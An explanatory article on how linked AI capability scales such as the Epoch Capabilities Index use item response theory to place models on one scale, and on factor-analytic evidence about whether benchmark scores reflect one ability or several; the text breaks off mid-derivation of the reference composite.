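# Bias in linked AI capability scales when models have several distinct capabilities

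## How can models that took different benchmarks be placed on one scale?

A linked capability scale is a single numerical scale for comparing AI models that took different tests. Its statistics come from item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that explain test scores by the test-taker's ability and the test's difficulty. Educational testers developed IRT to compare students who sit different exams. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a prominent scale of this kind for AI. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 set the ECI record in November 2026 with a score of 174. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores about 126 in Epoch AI's list of scores from before a recent change of method. It would be hard to find one test that measures both models well, since almost any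 test that challenges the newer model is far too difficult for the older one.

### Why single benchmarks run out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is usually a percentage between 0% and 100%. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks saturate in one to three years, meaning that the best models then score close to the maximum. The first version of GPT-4 already scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. A year and a half later, GPT-4o scored 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems for mathematicians. Two models may differ greatly in ability even if both score near 100% or both score near 0%.

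That is also why few models share the same tests. Running a new frontier model on an exhausted benchmark reveals little, as does running an old small model on one where it will get nothing right. Many scores come from developers' own reports, and developers choose what to report. Epoch AI gives priority to frontier models, according to a comment under its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, so its coverage of smaller ones is patchier. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. A full table of that size has 6,802 cells, so about four in five were empty.

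Any sensible method has to estimate test difficulty and model ability together. Averaging each model's available scores would not work, because a model that took only easy tests would come out ahead.

### The formula

Ho and colleagues assume that each model has one number for its capability, and that a score depends on how far this number lies above or below the benchmark's difficulty:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma(\alpha_b[C_m - D_b]), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

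$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, which on Epoch's scale is its ECI score. $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, in the same units, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope, which sets how fast expected scores rise with capability around that difficulty. The S-shaped function $\sigma$ converts any number into a share between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the bracket is zero and the expected score is 50%.

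Two benchmarks in Epoch AI's *Methodology* show the effect of the slope. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. For a model with a capability of 150, the expected score on ARC-AGI is σ(0.21 × (150 − 145.4)) = σ(0.97), or about 72%. On WeirdML it is σ(0.08 × 4.6) = σ(0.37), or about 59%. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 more to do so on WeirdML.

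A steep benchmark separates models of similar ability sharply, but only until their scores approach 100%. In early November 2026, the two top scores on the common scale were 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. For these models, the formula predicts ARC-AGI scores of 99.8% and 99.3%, which are too close to tell apart in practice, but WeirdML scores of 91% and 87%.

Scores near 0% or 100% give less information about capability because the curve is flatter there. At a score $s$, the curve rises by $\alpha_b s(1-s)$ for each point of capability, so it is about five times flatter at 95% than at 50%, and the same noise in the score makes the capability estimate about five times as uncertain. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a toy model of the ECI that has constant noise. In this example, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath determines a model's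 ECI to within 0.75 points either way, while a score of 95% determines it only to within 4 points.

### Bridges

The difficulties come from the overlap between the sets of models that took each benchmark. An example with two benchmarks and one shared model is enough to show how.

Turn the formula round. The inverse of σ is the logit, $\text{logit}(s) = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, so a score of $s$ means that the model's capability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty by $\text{logit}(s)/\alpha_b$. If one model took benchmarks 1 and 2, write this down for both and subtract. The capability drops out:

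$$D_2 - D_1 = \frac{\text{logit}(s_1)}{\alpha_1} - \frac{\text{logit}(s_2)}{\alpha_2}$$

GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, scored 91% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and 7% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of problems in the style of an American mathematics competition. Suppose for simplicity that every benchmark has a slope of 0.2. The logits of the two scores are 2.31 and −2.59, so OTIS Mock AIME lies (2.31 + 2.59)/0.2 = 24.5 points above GSM8K. GPT-5, at its medium setting, scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME and 25% on FrontierMath, which puts FrontierMath another 15 points up. FrontierMath is therefore 39.5 points above GSM8K, although no model in Epoch AI's published table for these three benchmarks took both.

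GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 are bridge models here because they took both benchmarks. The results of bridge models determine the relative difficulty of two benchmarks, or two groups of benchmarks. A bridge benchmark is one that two groups of models took, and its results determine the distance between the groups. OTIS Mock AIME is a bridge benchmark because both GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 took it. Subtracting the two models' equations for that benchmark cancels its difficulty and leaves a distance of (1.90 + 2.59)/0.2, or about 22 points, between the models. In a real table, the same cells are usually used for both purposes, but the distinction still matters because an unusual bridge model distorts the difficulties of benchmarks, while an unusual bridge benchmark distorts the distances between models.

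Five models in Epoch's table took both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, and each gives its own estimate of the gap, again with slopes of 0.2. Comparing these estimates helps show how reliable a single bridge is.

| Bridge model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | Implied gap in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 92% | 1% | 35.2 points |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 90% | 1% | 34.0 points |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 82% | 3% | 25.0 points |
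| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 7% | 24.5 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (May 2024) | 82% | 4% | 23.5 points |

Three of the five agree closely, and the two versions of GPT-4 differ from them by about ten points. Part of this difference comes from the flat end of the curve. A reported 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, and that rounding alone moves the gap by more than five points. The later models may also be better at OTIS Mock AIME than their results on school problems suggest, for example because they had more training on competition mathematics. Five pairs of scores are too few to distinguish between these explanations. The formula cannot represent the second one, because it treats every disagreement as noise.

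The slopes are also unknown, and one bridge model cannot determine them. Two bridge models can determine the ratio of the slopes. If models A and B both took both benchmarks, the difference between their logits on each benchmark is that benchmark's slope times the gap in capability between A and B. The gap is the same for both benchmarks, so dividing the first benchmark's difference by the second's gives $\alpha_1/\alpha_2$. Two models and two benchmarks provide exactly as many scores as there are free quantities, so the data can test the formula only if at least three models took both benchmarks.

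A computer fits the whole table at once. It starts with a guess for every capability, difficulty and slope, predicts each observed score, and adjusts all the values together until the total misfit between predicted and observed scores is as small as possible. Empty cells add nothing to the misfit. The estimate for GPT-4o mini therefore depends on every benchmark it took, and the estimated difficulty of each of those benchmarks depends on every other model that took it, so changing one score can affect estimates throughout the table. Epoch AI notes that a model's score may shift slightly when new results come in for other models.

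The joint fit can place models on one scale only if their results are connected. If the table split into two blocks with no model or benchmark in common, adding fifty points to every capability and difficulty in one block would leave every prediction unchanged. A weak connection is nearly as bad. Anthropic runs its own version of the index on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal benchmarks. Few results connect these to the public data, which is why, according to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

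### Zero and unit

Even a well-connected table does not determine the zero or the unit of the scale. The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction. Dividing them all by some number and multiplying every slope by that number has no effect on predictions either. The zero and unit are therefore conventions, as they are for temperature, and setting them requires anchors, which are models or benchmarks with chosen fixed values.

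Ho and colleagues anchored their scale on a benchmark by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The public index is anchored on these two models instead, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. To convert a score from one scale to the other, you multiply by one constant and add another. A difference of 0.84 on the old scale equals 20 points on the index, so one old unit is about 24 points. GPT-4, at 1.60 on the old scale, should therefore be near 125 on the index. Epoch's later list, which uses more data, puts it at 126.

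A score of 174 therefore has meaning only relative to the two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. It places Claude Fable 5.2 above GPT-5 by 1.2 times the distance between the anchors. The anchors have no error bars because their scores are fixed by definition, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. If there is only one ability, changing the anchors only changes the units, like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but the choice matters more when there are several abilities.

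### From the first version to the present index

In the November 2025 version, Ho and colleagues left out any model with three or fewer benchmark results. They fitted the rest by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared differences between predicted and observed scores, and added a mild penalty on large parameter values to keep the fit stable. Some of the 1,324 scores came from Epoch's own test runs and the rest from outside sources, where the set-up often differed between models.

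Classical IRT uses right-or-wrong answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues used whole-benchmark averages instead, because for many benchmarks nobody publishes models' answers to individual questions. This choice affects everything built on their paper. As they point out, it makes the result depend on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. For example, arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty roughly doubles its weight.

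In November 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) kept the index's formula but replaced the fitting procedure with a Bayesian one, which yields a probability distribution for each capability, difficulty and slope instead of one best value. The published ECI is now the mean of a model's capability distribution, and the 90% interval runs from its 5th to its 95th percentile. This allows direct comparisons between models. For example, Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. The new procedure changed scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4.

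The entry rule is now stricter. A model needs at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9, after an adjustment that Epoch AI calls normalization, so four scores at the ceiling are no longer enough. A model that qualifies keeps all its scores, including the extreme ones.

The new version also treats noise differently, assuming that scores scatter less as they approach 0% or 100%. A benchmark with a typical error of 10 percentage points in the middle of the range has an error of about 4 points at an expected score of 95%. High scores therefore retain more information than they would under constant noise. The probability distribution that Epoch uses to model this cannot produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch clips perfect scores to 0.999 and zero scores to 0.001. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) found that the treatment of perfect scores affects the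 results.

Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks. Epoch says it is actively adding more, so that figure is best read as a minimum.

### The assumption of one ability

All of this assumes that a model's capability is a single number, $C_m$. Ho and colleagues write that this is "of course not the case", and that they chose it for simplicity, to see whether the simplest version would be informative. It was, since even with one number per model, the fitted values accounted on average for 81% of the variation in scores (an R² of 0.81) on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Some of the errors were systematic, however. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involves images. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

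Suppose models have two abilities, knowledge $k$ and agentic skill $a$, where agentic skill is the ability to carry out long tasks with many steps. Each is a factor, meaning an ability that statisticians infer from how benchmark scores rise and fall together. A benchmark's loading on a factor is how strongly its score depends on that factor. For example, a quiz on facts has a high loading on $k$ and almost none on $a$. A model's capability profile is its set of values on all the factors, such as $k$ = 150 and $a$ = 140.

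Reducing a profile to one number requires a composite, a weighted sum of the abilities. With equal weights, this model gets 145. If the user of the scale wants equal weights, those weights define the target composite. Now suppose that quizzes supply most of the links in the table, and that the fitted scale in effect weights $k$ at 0.8 and $a$ at 0.2. This change in the weights, which comes from the benchmarks and models that link the scale, is its tilt. The model now gets 148, and the extra three points are linking bias, the systematic gap between a model's linked score and its value on the target composite. A second model with the opposite profile, $k$ = 140 and $a$ = 150, gets 142 on the linked scale, although the two models are equal on the target composite. More scores from the same mix of benchmarks and models would narrow the error bars around both linked scores but would not close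 the six-point gap between them.

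## Do benchmark scores reflect one capability or several?

The six-point gap in that example arises because the two models have opposite profiles. If knowledge and agentic skill always rose together, every weighting would put models in the same order, and a tilt would do no harm. How much it matters to assume a single ability therefore depends on how closely different abilities rise together in real models. Statistical studies of benchmark scores consistently find a large common factor, but they disagree about how much of the variation other factors explain. None of the studies with thousands of models includes agentic tasks, which appear only in studies of far fewer models.

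### Correlations between benchmarks

Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in its database. A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models tested on both in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Epoch sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and found a median of 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. (One passage on Epoch's page swaps these two numbers, but Epoch also says that correlations are nearly as high across categories as within them, which is consistent only with the order given here.) A model's rank on a mathematics benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a coding benchmark almost as well as its rank on another coding benchmark does.

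The individual correlations are rough because Epoch required only five shared models per pair. With five models, the rank correlation between two unrelated benchmarks has a standard deviation of 1/√(5 − 1), or 0.5. The benchmarks also correlate with the ECI, at a median of 0.90, partly because the index includes them. The lowest of these correlations is 0.46, so at least one benchmark ranks models quite differently from the index.

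### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) condenses a table of scores. After the scores on each benchmark are rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

With two benchmarks the calculation takes one line. Let $x$ be the rescaled score on a quiz that measures knowledge $k$, $y$ the rescaled score on a computer-use test that measures agentic skill $a$, and $r$ the correlation between them:

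$$\text{Var}\left(\frac{x+y}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = 1 + r, \qquad \text{Var}\left(\frac{x-y}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = 1 - r$$

The total variance is 2. If $r$ is positive, the first component is the general level $x+y$, which accounts for a share of $(1+r)/2$, and the contrast between quiz and computer use accounts for the rest. At $r = 0.8$, the shares are 90% and 10%. With $n$ benchmarks that all correlate at $r$, the first component's share is $(1+(n-1)r)/n$, which is close to $r$ when $n$ is large. The first component's share therefore mostly restates the average correlation, and it will be large whenever benchmarks correlate strongly, whatever the reason.

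*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Greg Burnham, Epoch AI, 2025) reports a PCA of the data behind the index, limited to benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half of the variance. All its weights were positive, so models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others.

Burnham used parallel analysis to decide how many components reflected more than noise, comparing the variance of each with that of components from random tables of the same shape. Even pure noise has a largest component, because some weighted sum always varies most by chance. Burnham's first component had far more variance than its random counterpart, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise.

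Even if the second component is borderline, its weights form a recognisable pattern. The largest positive weights are on The Agent Company (simulated office work), OSUniverse and OSWorld (operating a computer), and a test set in the factory-building game Factorio. The largest negative weights are on two tests of visual understanding and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, so Burnham calls it "Claudiness". The five lowest were all from OpenAI, including both the small GPT-4o mini and the much stronger GPT-5.

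Twelve benchmarks make up 80% of the first component, and only one of them, the FrontierMath tier, is among the seven that dominate the second. Coding tests such as SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real software bugs, count towards "general capability" in this analysis, but tests of office work and computer use barely do.

PCA also needs a complete table, and this one had many empty cells. Burnham filled them with weighted averages from the five most similar models. These values follow the pattern of the other columns by construction, which can strengthen the general component. Where only a few models took a benchmark, this method can also copy their peculiarities to many others. Unless the random tables are filled in the same way, they are too lenient a standard for a borderline component.

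### Where one ability predicts badly

A missing ability should also show up in the errors of a one-ability fit. In the earlier example, the knowledgeable model has a linked score of 148 and the agentic model has 142. On a benchmark that depends only on agentic skill, with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.2, the one-ability formula predicts 65% for the knowledgeable model and 35% for the agentic one. Their agentic skills are 140 and 150, so they actually score 27% and 73%. The errors would be in the same direction on other agentic benchmarks.

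In Ho and colleagues' fit, the errors on coding and image benchmarks vary by developer in this way. On SWE-bench Verified, the predicted score was too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, where models infer a location from images, the predictions were mostly too high for Claude models and too low for Gemini models. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks with images. The evidence does seem weak, since they picked these two benchmarks because the fit was poor there. Burnham's second component does not independently confirm the finding, because it comes from essentially the same data.

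On most benchmarks the errors are moderate. Ho and colleagues report an R² of 0.81 for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, which falls to 0.71 if the cutoff is 25. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) gets similar results from a one-factor fit to more recent data, covering 40 benchmark series from 2024 to 2026, including agentic and terminal-use tests. The correlation between observed and fitted scores has a median of 0.88 and a minimum of 0.70. Squared, these correlations imply that one ability accounts for about 77% of the variation on a typical benchmark and 49% on the worst. These figures somewhat overstate how well the one-ability model fits, because each score also helped to determine the fit.

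A stricter check uses a measurement from outside the table. The research organisation METR estimates time horizons, which are how long people take to do the tasks that an AI model can complete at a given success rate. The capability scores of Ho and colleagues predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. The pooled score therefore contains information about long software tasks that most single benchmarks lack. However, both the pooled score and the time horizon rise with release date, which alone would make them correlate.

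### Evidence from individual answers

Benchmark averages hide differences between individual questions. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 4,000 models' answers to individual questions on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models. The leaderboard has six benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA (graduate-level science), MATH Level 5 (school competition mathematics), BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning puzzles), MuSR (multi-step informal reasoning) and IFEval (following precise instructions). Hardy and colleagues drew 400 random sets of questions from these benchmarks and fitted six possible structures of ability to each set.

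The structure they prefer is the bifactor model. Every answer depends on a general factor $g$ and on one factor $s_b$ that belongs only to the benchmark $b$ from which the question comes:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\lambda_g\, g + \lambda_b\, s_b - d)$$

Here $d$ is the question's difficulty, and $\lambda_g$ and $\lambda_b$ are its loadings. The seven factors are uncorrelated by assumption, so $s_b$ captures only how much better or worse a model does on that benchmark than expected from its general level.

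To compare the structures, Hardy and colleagues predicted answers that they had left out of the fit. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher predicted probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The last column of the table shows RMSEA, which measures how badly a structure reproduces the correlations between questions, so lower is better.

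| Structure | Assumption | Held-out AUC | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single factor | One ability behind all answers | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Separate factors | One ability per benchmark, all unrelated | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| Hierarchical | One ability per benchmark, all driven by a general one | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Correlated factors | One ability per benchmark, free to correlate | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| Bifactor | A general ability plus one per benchmark, all unrelated | 0.95 | 0.05 |
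| Correlated bifactor | As bifactor, but the benchmark abilities may correlate | 0.77 | 0.04 |

A single factor predicts well, but the bifactor model, which allows for several abilities, predicts clearly better. It halves the share of wrongly ordered pairs, from 10% to 5%. Median scores over the random sets are lower but show a similar gap, with 0.91 for the bifactor model and 0.87 for the single factor.

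Separate, unrelated factors for each benchmark predict as well as the bifactor model in this test, because each AI model had already answered other questions from the same benchmark. They would be useless for a linked scale, which has to predict how an AI model would do on benchmarks it never took. The bifactor model's high AUC therefore supports the benchmark-specific factors, while the evidence for the general factor comes from the correlations.

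Most of the specific factors are also hard to measure. On a scale where 1 means no measurement noise, Hardy and colleagues estimate median reliabilities on held-out data of 0.85 for the general factor, 0.68 for the IFEval factor, 0.62 for the MATH factor and below 0.3 for each of the other four. In these benchmarks, then, instruction following and mathematics can be distinguished from general capability, but the other specific factors hardly can. Hardy and colleagues add that bifactor models tend to overstate the general factor in data on people, and nobody knows whether the same holds for language models.

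In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. For each suitable pair of benchmarks, they predicted held-out answers twice, once with a single ability for both benchmarks and once with a separate ability for each. For pairs of capability benchmarks that share a label, such as reasoning, separate abilities raised the AUC by only 0.012 on average. This means that about one more in every 80 pairs of a right and a wrong answer was ordered correctly.

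Whether benchmarks were labeled reasoning or knowledge made little difference. Using separate abilities for a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark gave a gain of 0.011, compared with 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks and 0.002 for two knowledge benchmarks. If reasoning and knowledge were distinct abilities in these models, the mixed pairs should have gained the most. The method can detect a real separation, since the gain was 0.062 for pairs in which one benchmark tested refusing harmful requests and the other tested not refusing harmless ones. Models that do well on one of these tend to do badly on the other.

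The gain may be so much smaller than in the leaderboard data partly because the studies use different statistical models, but the choice of AI models probably matters too. Desai and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, which have extra training in following requests. The leaderboard also includes models without that training, and IFEval scores are sensitive to the difference. An ability can only appear as a separate factor if the models in the pool differ in it. The choice of tasks matters as well, because Desai and colleagues left out every task that takes more than one exchange, which excludes all agentic work.

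A factor may reflect how models are tested rather than an ability. Desai and colleagues compared reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks and found that the scoring method predicted which benchmarks agreed. Benchmarks on which another AI model grades free-form answers resembled each other more than benchmarks on the same subject did. A computer-use factor could similarly reflect how well a model handles the testing software.

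Even a single benchmark can measure separate abilities. MMLU, an older test of knowledge, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, used answers from 1,000 open models to fit one ability for the science and mathematics subjects and another for the rest. The two abilities correlated at 0.965, but fitting both still predicted held-out answers better than fitting a single ability. With so many answers, even a tiny departure from a single ability is detectable, so detecting a second ability is only weak evidence that it matters in practice.

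The number of models can also overstate the amount of independent evidence. The 1,000 entries in that study came from only 50 combinations of base model family and size, because people upload many variants of the same model. Hardy and colleagues' pool also contains many related models.

### How size and release date strengthen the general factor

Researchers borrowed factor analysis of language models from psychology, where people's scores on different mental tests nearly always correlate positively. Burnell and colleagues (2023) applied it to 29 models and found several factors, including reasoning and comprehension. Ilić and Gignac (2024) used 591 models and 12 benchmarks and reported a general factor that explained about 66% of the variance. Both studies treated models much as psychologists treat people. But one model may be a thousand times larger or several years newer than another,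 and both differences affect scores on almost every benchmark at once.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argued that the general factor in these studies is largely a proxy for model size. He analyzed the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he subtracted the scores predicted from each model's number of parameters. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance explained by all the factors, and model size accounted for 47% of the differences between models on that factor.

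That makes size important, but it does not make the general factor an illusion, as Kearns concludes. A correlation of 0.48 among models of equal size is still substantial. Size alone is also a poor substitute for capability estimates. Kearns predicted the highest scores on a subtask left out of the analysis with an average squared error of 1.47 using five principal components from the other subtasks, compared with 3.56 using size.

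Kearns's strongest evidence is that the dominant factor breaks up in his own model, which adjusts for size and converts scores with a logit. Three factors then account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variance. The shares are almost the same (41%, 37% and 14%) when he applies the logit but leaves size out, so the change of scale seems to break up the factor, and adjusting for size adds little. Kearns also allows the factors to correlate, so all three could still have a common cause.

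Release date works like size, and a small calculation shows how strongly. Suppose that among models from the same month, knowledge $k$ and agentic skill $a$ are completely unrelated, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. Suppose also that both rise by 13 points a year, roughly the pace that Ho and colleagues estimated for frontier models, converted to ECI points. If the pool covers $T$ years evenly, progress over time adds a shared variance of $(13T)^2/12$ to both abilities, and their correlation becomes

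$$r = \frac{(13T)^2/12}{(13T)^2/12 + 25}$$

| Release dates in the pool | Correlation of $k$ and $a$ | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| Same month | about 0 | about 50% |
| 1 year | 0.36 | 68% |
| 3 years | 0.84 | 92% |
| 5 years | 0.93 | 97% |

The two abilities are equally separate in every row, and only the range of dates changes. Differences in date range also make correlations from different benchmarks hard to compare. Epoch AI points out that METR's time horizons cover models from 2019 to 2025, while the long-text benchmark Fiction.liveBench covers only models since December 2024. Almost any benchmark will rank a 2025 model above a 2019 one, as the time horizons do.

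In real data, removing the trend over time weakens the general factor but does not eliminate it. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks. The first component explained 90% of the variance, and 77% after he removed a straight-line trend over time from each benchmark. Models that beat the trend on one benchmark thus tended to beat it on the others, so the time trend alone does not explain why the scores are correlated.

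Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% among eight models from the year to March 2024, to 80% among seven from the following months, and to 64% among four from September 2024 onwards. He acknowledges that four models are too few to support a trend. He also argues that most correlations turn negative once he subtracts the first component, and takes this as a sign of specialised abilities beneath it. The average correlation is then −0.24, close to what arithmetic alone predicts. When a component weights five benchmarks about equally, the remainders of each model's five scores add up to roughly zero, and five equally variable quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of −1/4. Only the pattern around that average is informative. Hard mathematics and graduate-level science stayed positively correlated, as did school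 mathematics and programming, but with 19 models even this is tentative.

Whether to remove the trend depends on the comparison. Newer models really are better at most things, so a scale meant to compare GPT-4 with Claude Fable 5.2 should include that shared progress. The trend doesn't help a buyer choose between two models from the same month, so the detrended figure is more relevant to that choice.

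### Deep or contingent?

Burnham describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers improve them all at once because customers want models that can do many things. The common factor in the scores would then reflect developers' plans more than how the models work.

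Burnham takes "Claudiness" as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. He thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, although such training could also improve performance on other tasks.

The leaderboard data give some support to each side. Hardy and colleagues found that larger models scored much higher on the general factor, while most benchmark-specific factors hardly changed with size, as the deep explanation predicts, at least for scaling up. But instruction-tuned models scored much higher on the IFEval factor and lower on the MuSR factor, so instruction tuning seems to improve one skill while weakening another. Both findings come from comparing existing models, so other differences between the models may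 explain them.

Psychologists have had a similar dispute since the early twentieth century. Charles Spearman attributed the correlations between mental tests to one general intelligence. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that the same correlations would arise if the tests drew on overlapping samples of many small abilities. More such correlations cannot settle the question, because both theories predict them. For AI, Burnham suggests finding an unusual task that is absent from the training data and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. This is hard for outsiders, who do not know what the training data contain.

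If the deep explanation is right, the links between benchmarks on a linked scale should hold for new models too. Under the contingent explanation, the links depend on developers continuing to improve all capabilities together, and a company that specialised could weaken them within a single generation of models.

### What a dominant first factor licenses

A large first component justifies using one number to compare models that are far apart, but gives much weaker support for doing so when they are close. If $k$ and $a$ correlate at 0.8 across a pool of models and each has a standard deviation of 10 points, the first component has 90% of the variance. The difference $k - a$ still varies across models with a standard deviation of √(100 + 100 − 160), or about 6.3 points.

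Suppose one model leads another by 5 points on the equally weighted average, which was the gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra on the index in November 2026. If the abilities are normally distributed, the model with the lower average has a 26% chance of being ahead on one of the two abilities. The chance falls to 2.5% with a 10-point lead and is negligible with a 20-point lead. These percentages follow from the assumed correlation and are not estimates for the two real models.

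Real rankings behave similarly. When Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the leaderboard by the general factor, after adjusting for model size, tuning and uploader, about 90% of models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% did. Paquin and Jain found that choosing the 50 best models by overall MMLU score misses about 22% of the 50 best in science and mathematics, although the two abilities within MMLU correlate at 0.965. Noise in the scores probably accounts for part of both results.

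A dominant factor can therefore support a rough estimate of a missing score, or a comparison between models several generations apart. It cannot show that the leading model among close rivals also leads in coding or computer use, or that training in one field will improve another. Whether training carries over depends on which of Burnham's two worlds is real. A dominant factor also gives no information about abilities that the benchmarks omit or barely cover, which in the largest of these studies include all agentic work.

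## What does the single number measure when there are several capabilities?

A one-ability fit returns one number per model, whatever mixture of abilities produced the scores. If the benchmarks depend on two abilities, that number is roughly a weighted sum of the two. The weights follow automatically from which benchmarks are in the table, how steeply their scores rise with ability, and how closely the abilities correlate across models. For a small example, a short calculation gives the weights.

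### Scores that depend on two abilities

Suppose a benchmark's expected score depends on both knowledge $k$ and agentic skill $a$:

$$\text{logit}(\text{score}) = w_k\,k + w_a\,a - d$$

Here $w_k$ and $w_a$ are the benchmark's loadings and $d$ is its difficulty. A quiz on facts might have $w_k = 1$ and $w_a = 0$, a computer-use test the reverse, and a test of fixing software bugs something in between. If one loading is zero, the formula reduces to the one-ability formula, with the other loading as the slope.

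The formula assumes that a surplus of one ability makes up for a lack of the other. Fang (2008), in *Using a Projection Method to Estimate Subscores from Tests with Multidimensional Structures*, recounts an old objection that a pupil who cannot read a story problem gets nothing from being good at mathematics. On this view, perhaps the formula should multiply the chances of success on each ability instead of adding the abilities. The same worry applies to a model that knows the relevant facts but cannot operate the software. Fang cites a 1990 comparison that found little practical difference between the two versions, especially when the abilities are correlated. The choice could matter more for models that are much stronger in one ability than the other.

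With the additive formula, a benchmark cannot separate models that have the same value of $w_k k + w_a a$. If both loadings are 0.5, a model with $k = 1$ and $a = 3$ has the same expected score as one with $k = 2$ and $a = 2$. Antal (2007), in *On multidimensional item response theory*, proved more generally that in any statistical model where the expected score never rises and then falls along a straight line through the space of abilities, each question in effect measures a single ability, which may be a blend.

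So one benchmark always fits on one scale, but problems arise when benchmarks with different blends of abilities share a scale. If every benchmark loaded on the two abilities in a ratio of two to one, the linked scale would weight them two thirds and one third no matter which benchmarks a model took, and there would be no tilt. This is one of two situations that Fang says justify a single overall score. The other is when the abilities are highly correlated.

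### The reference composite

In a simple example, three benchmarks test only knowledge and one tests only agentic ability, all with a loading of 1. Knowledge $k$ and agentic ability $a$ are both measured in standard deviations from the average model, and they correlate at 0.8. Apart from the difficulties, the expected logits on the four benchmarks are then $k$, $k$, $k$ and $a$.

The one-ability fit has to imitate all four columns with a single number $C$, stretched or shrunk by each benchmark's slope. The share of a column's variance that $C$ can reproduce is its squared correlation with that column. The best $C$ therefore makes

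$$3\,\text{corr}(C,k)^2 + \text{corr}(C,a)^2$$

as large as possible. Knowledge counts three times because it fills three columns. This is the first principal component again, this time of the expected logits.

Educational statisticians call the result the reference composite. For any set of benchmarks, its weights $v$ are the solution of

$$A^{\mathsf T}A\,\Sigma\, v = \lambda v$$

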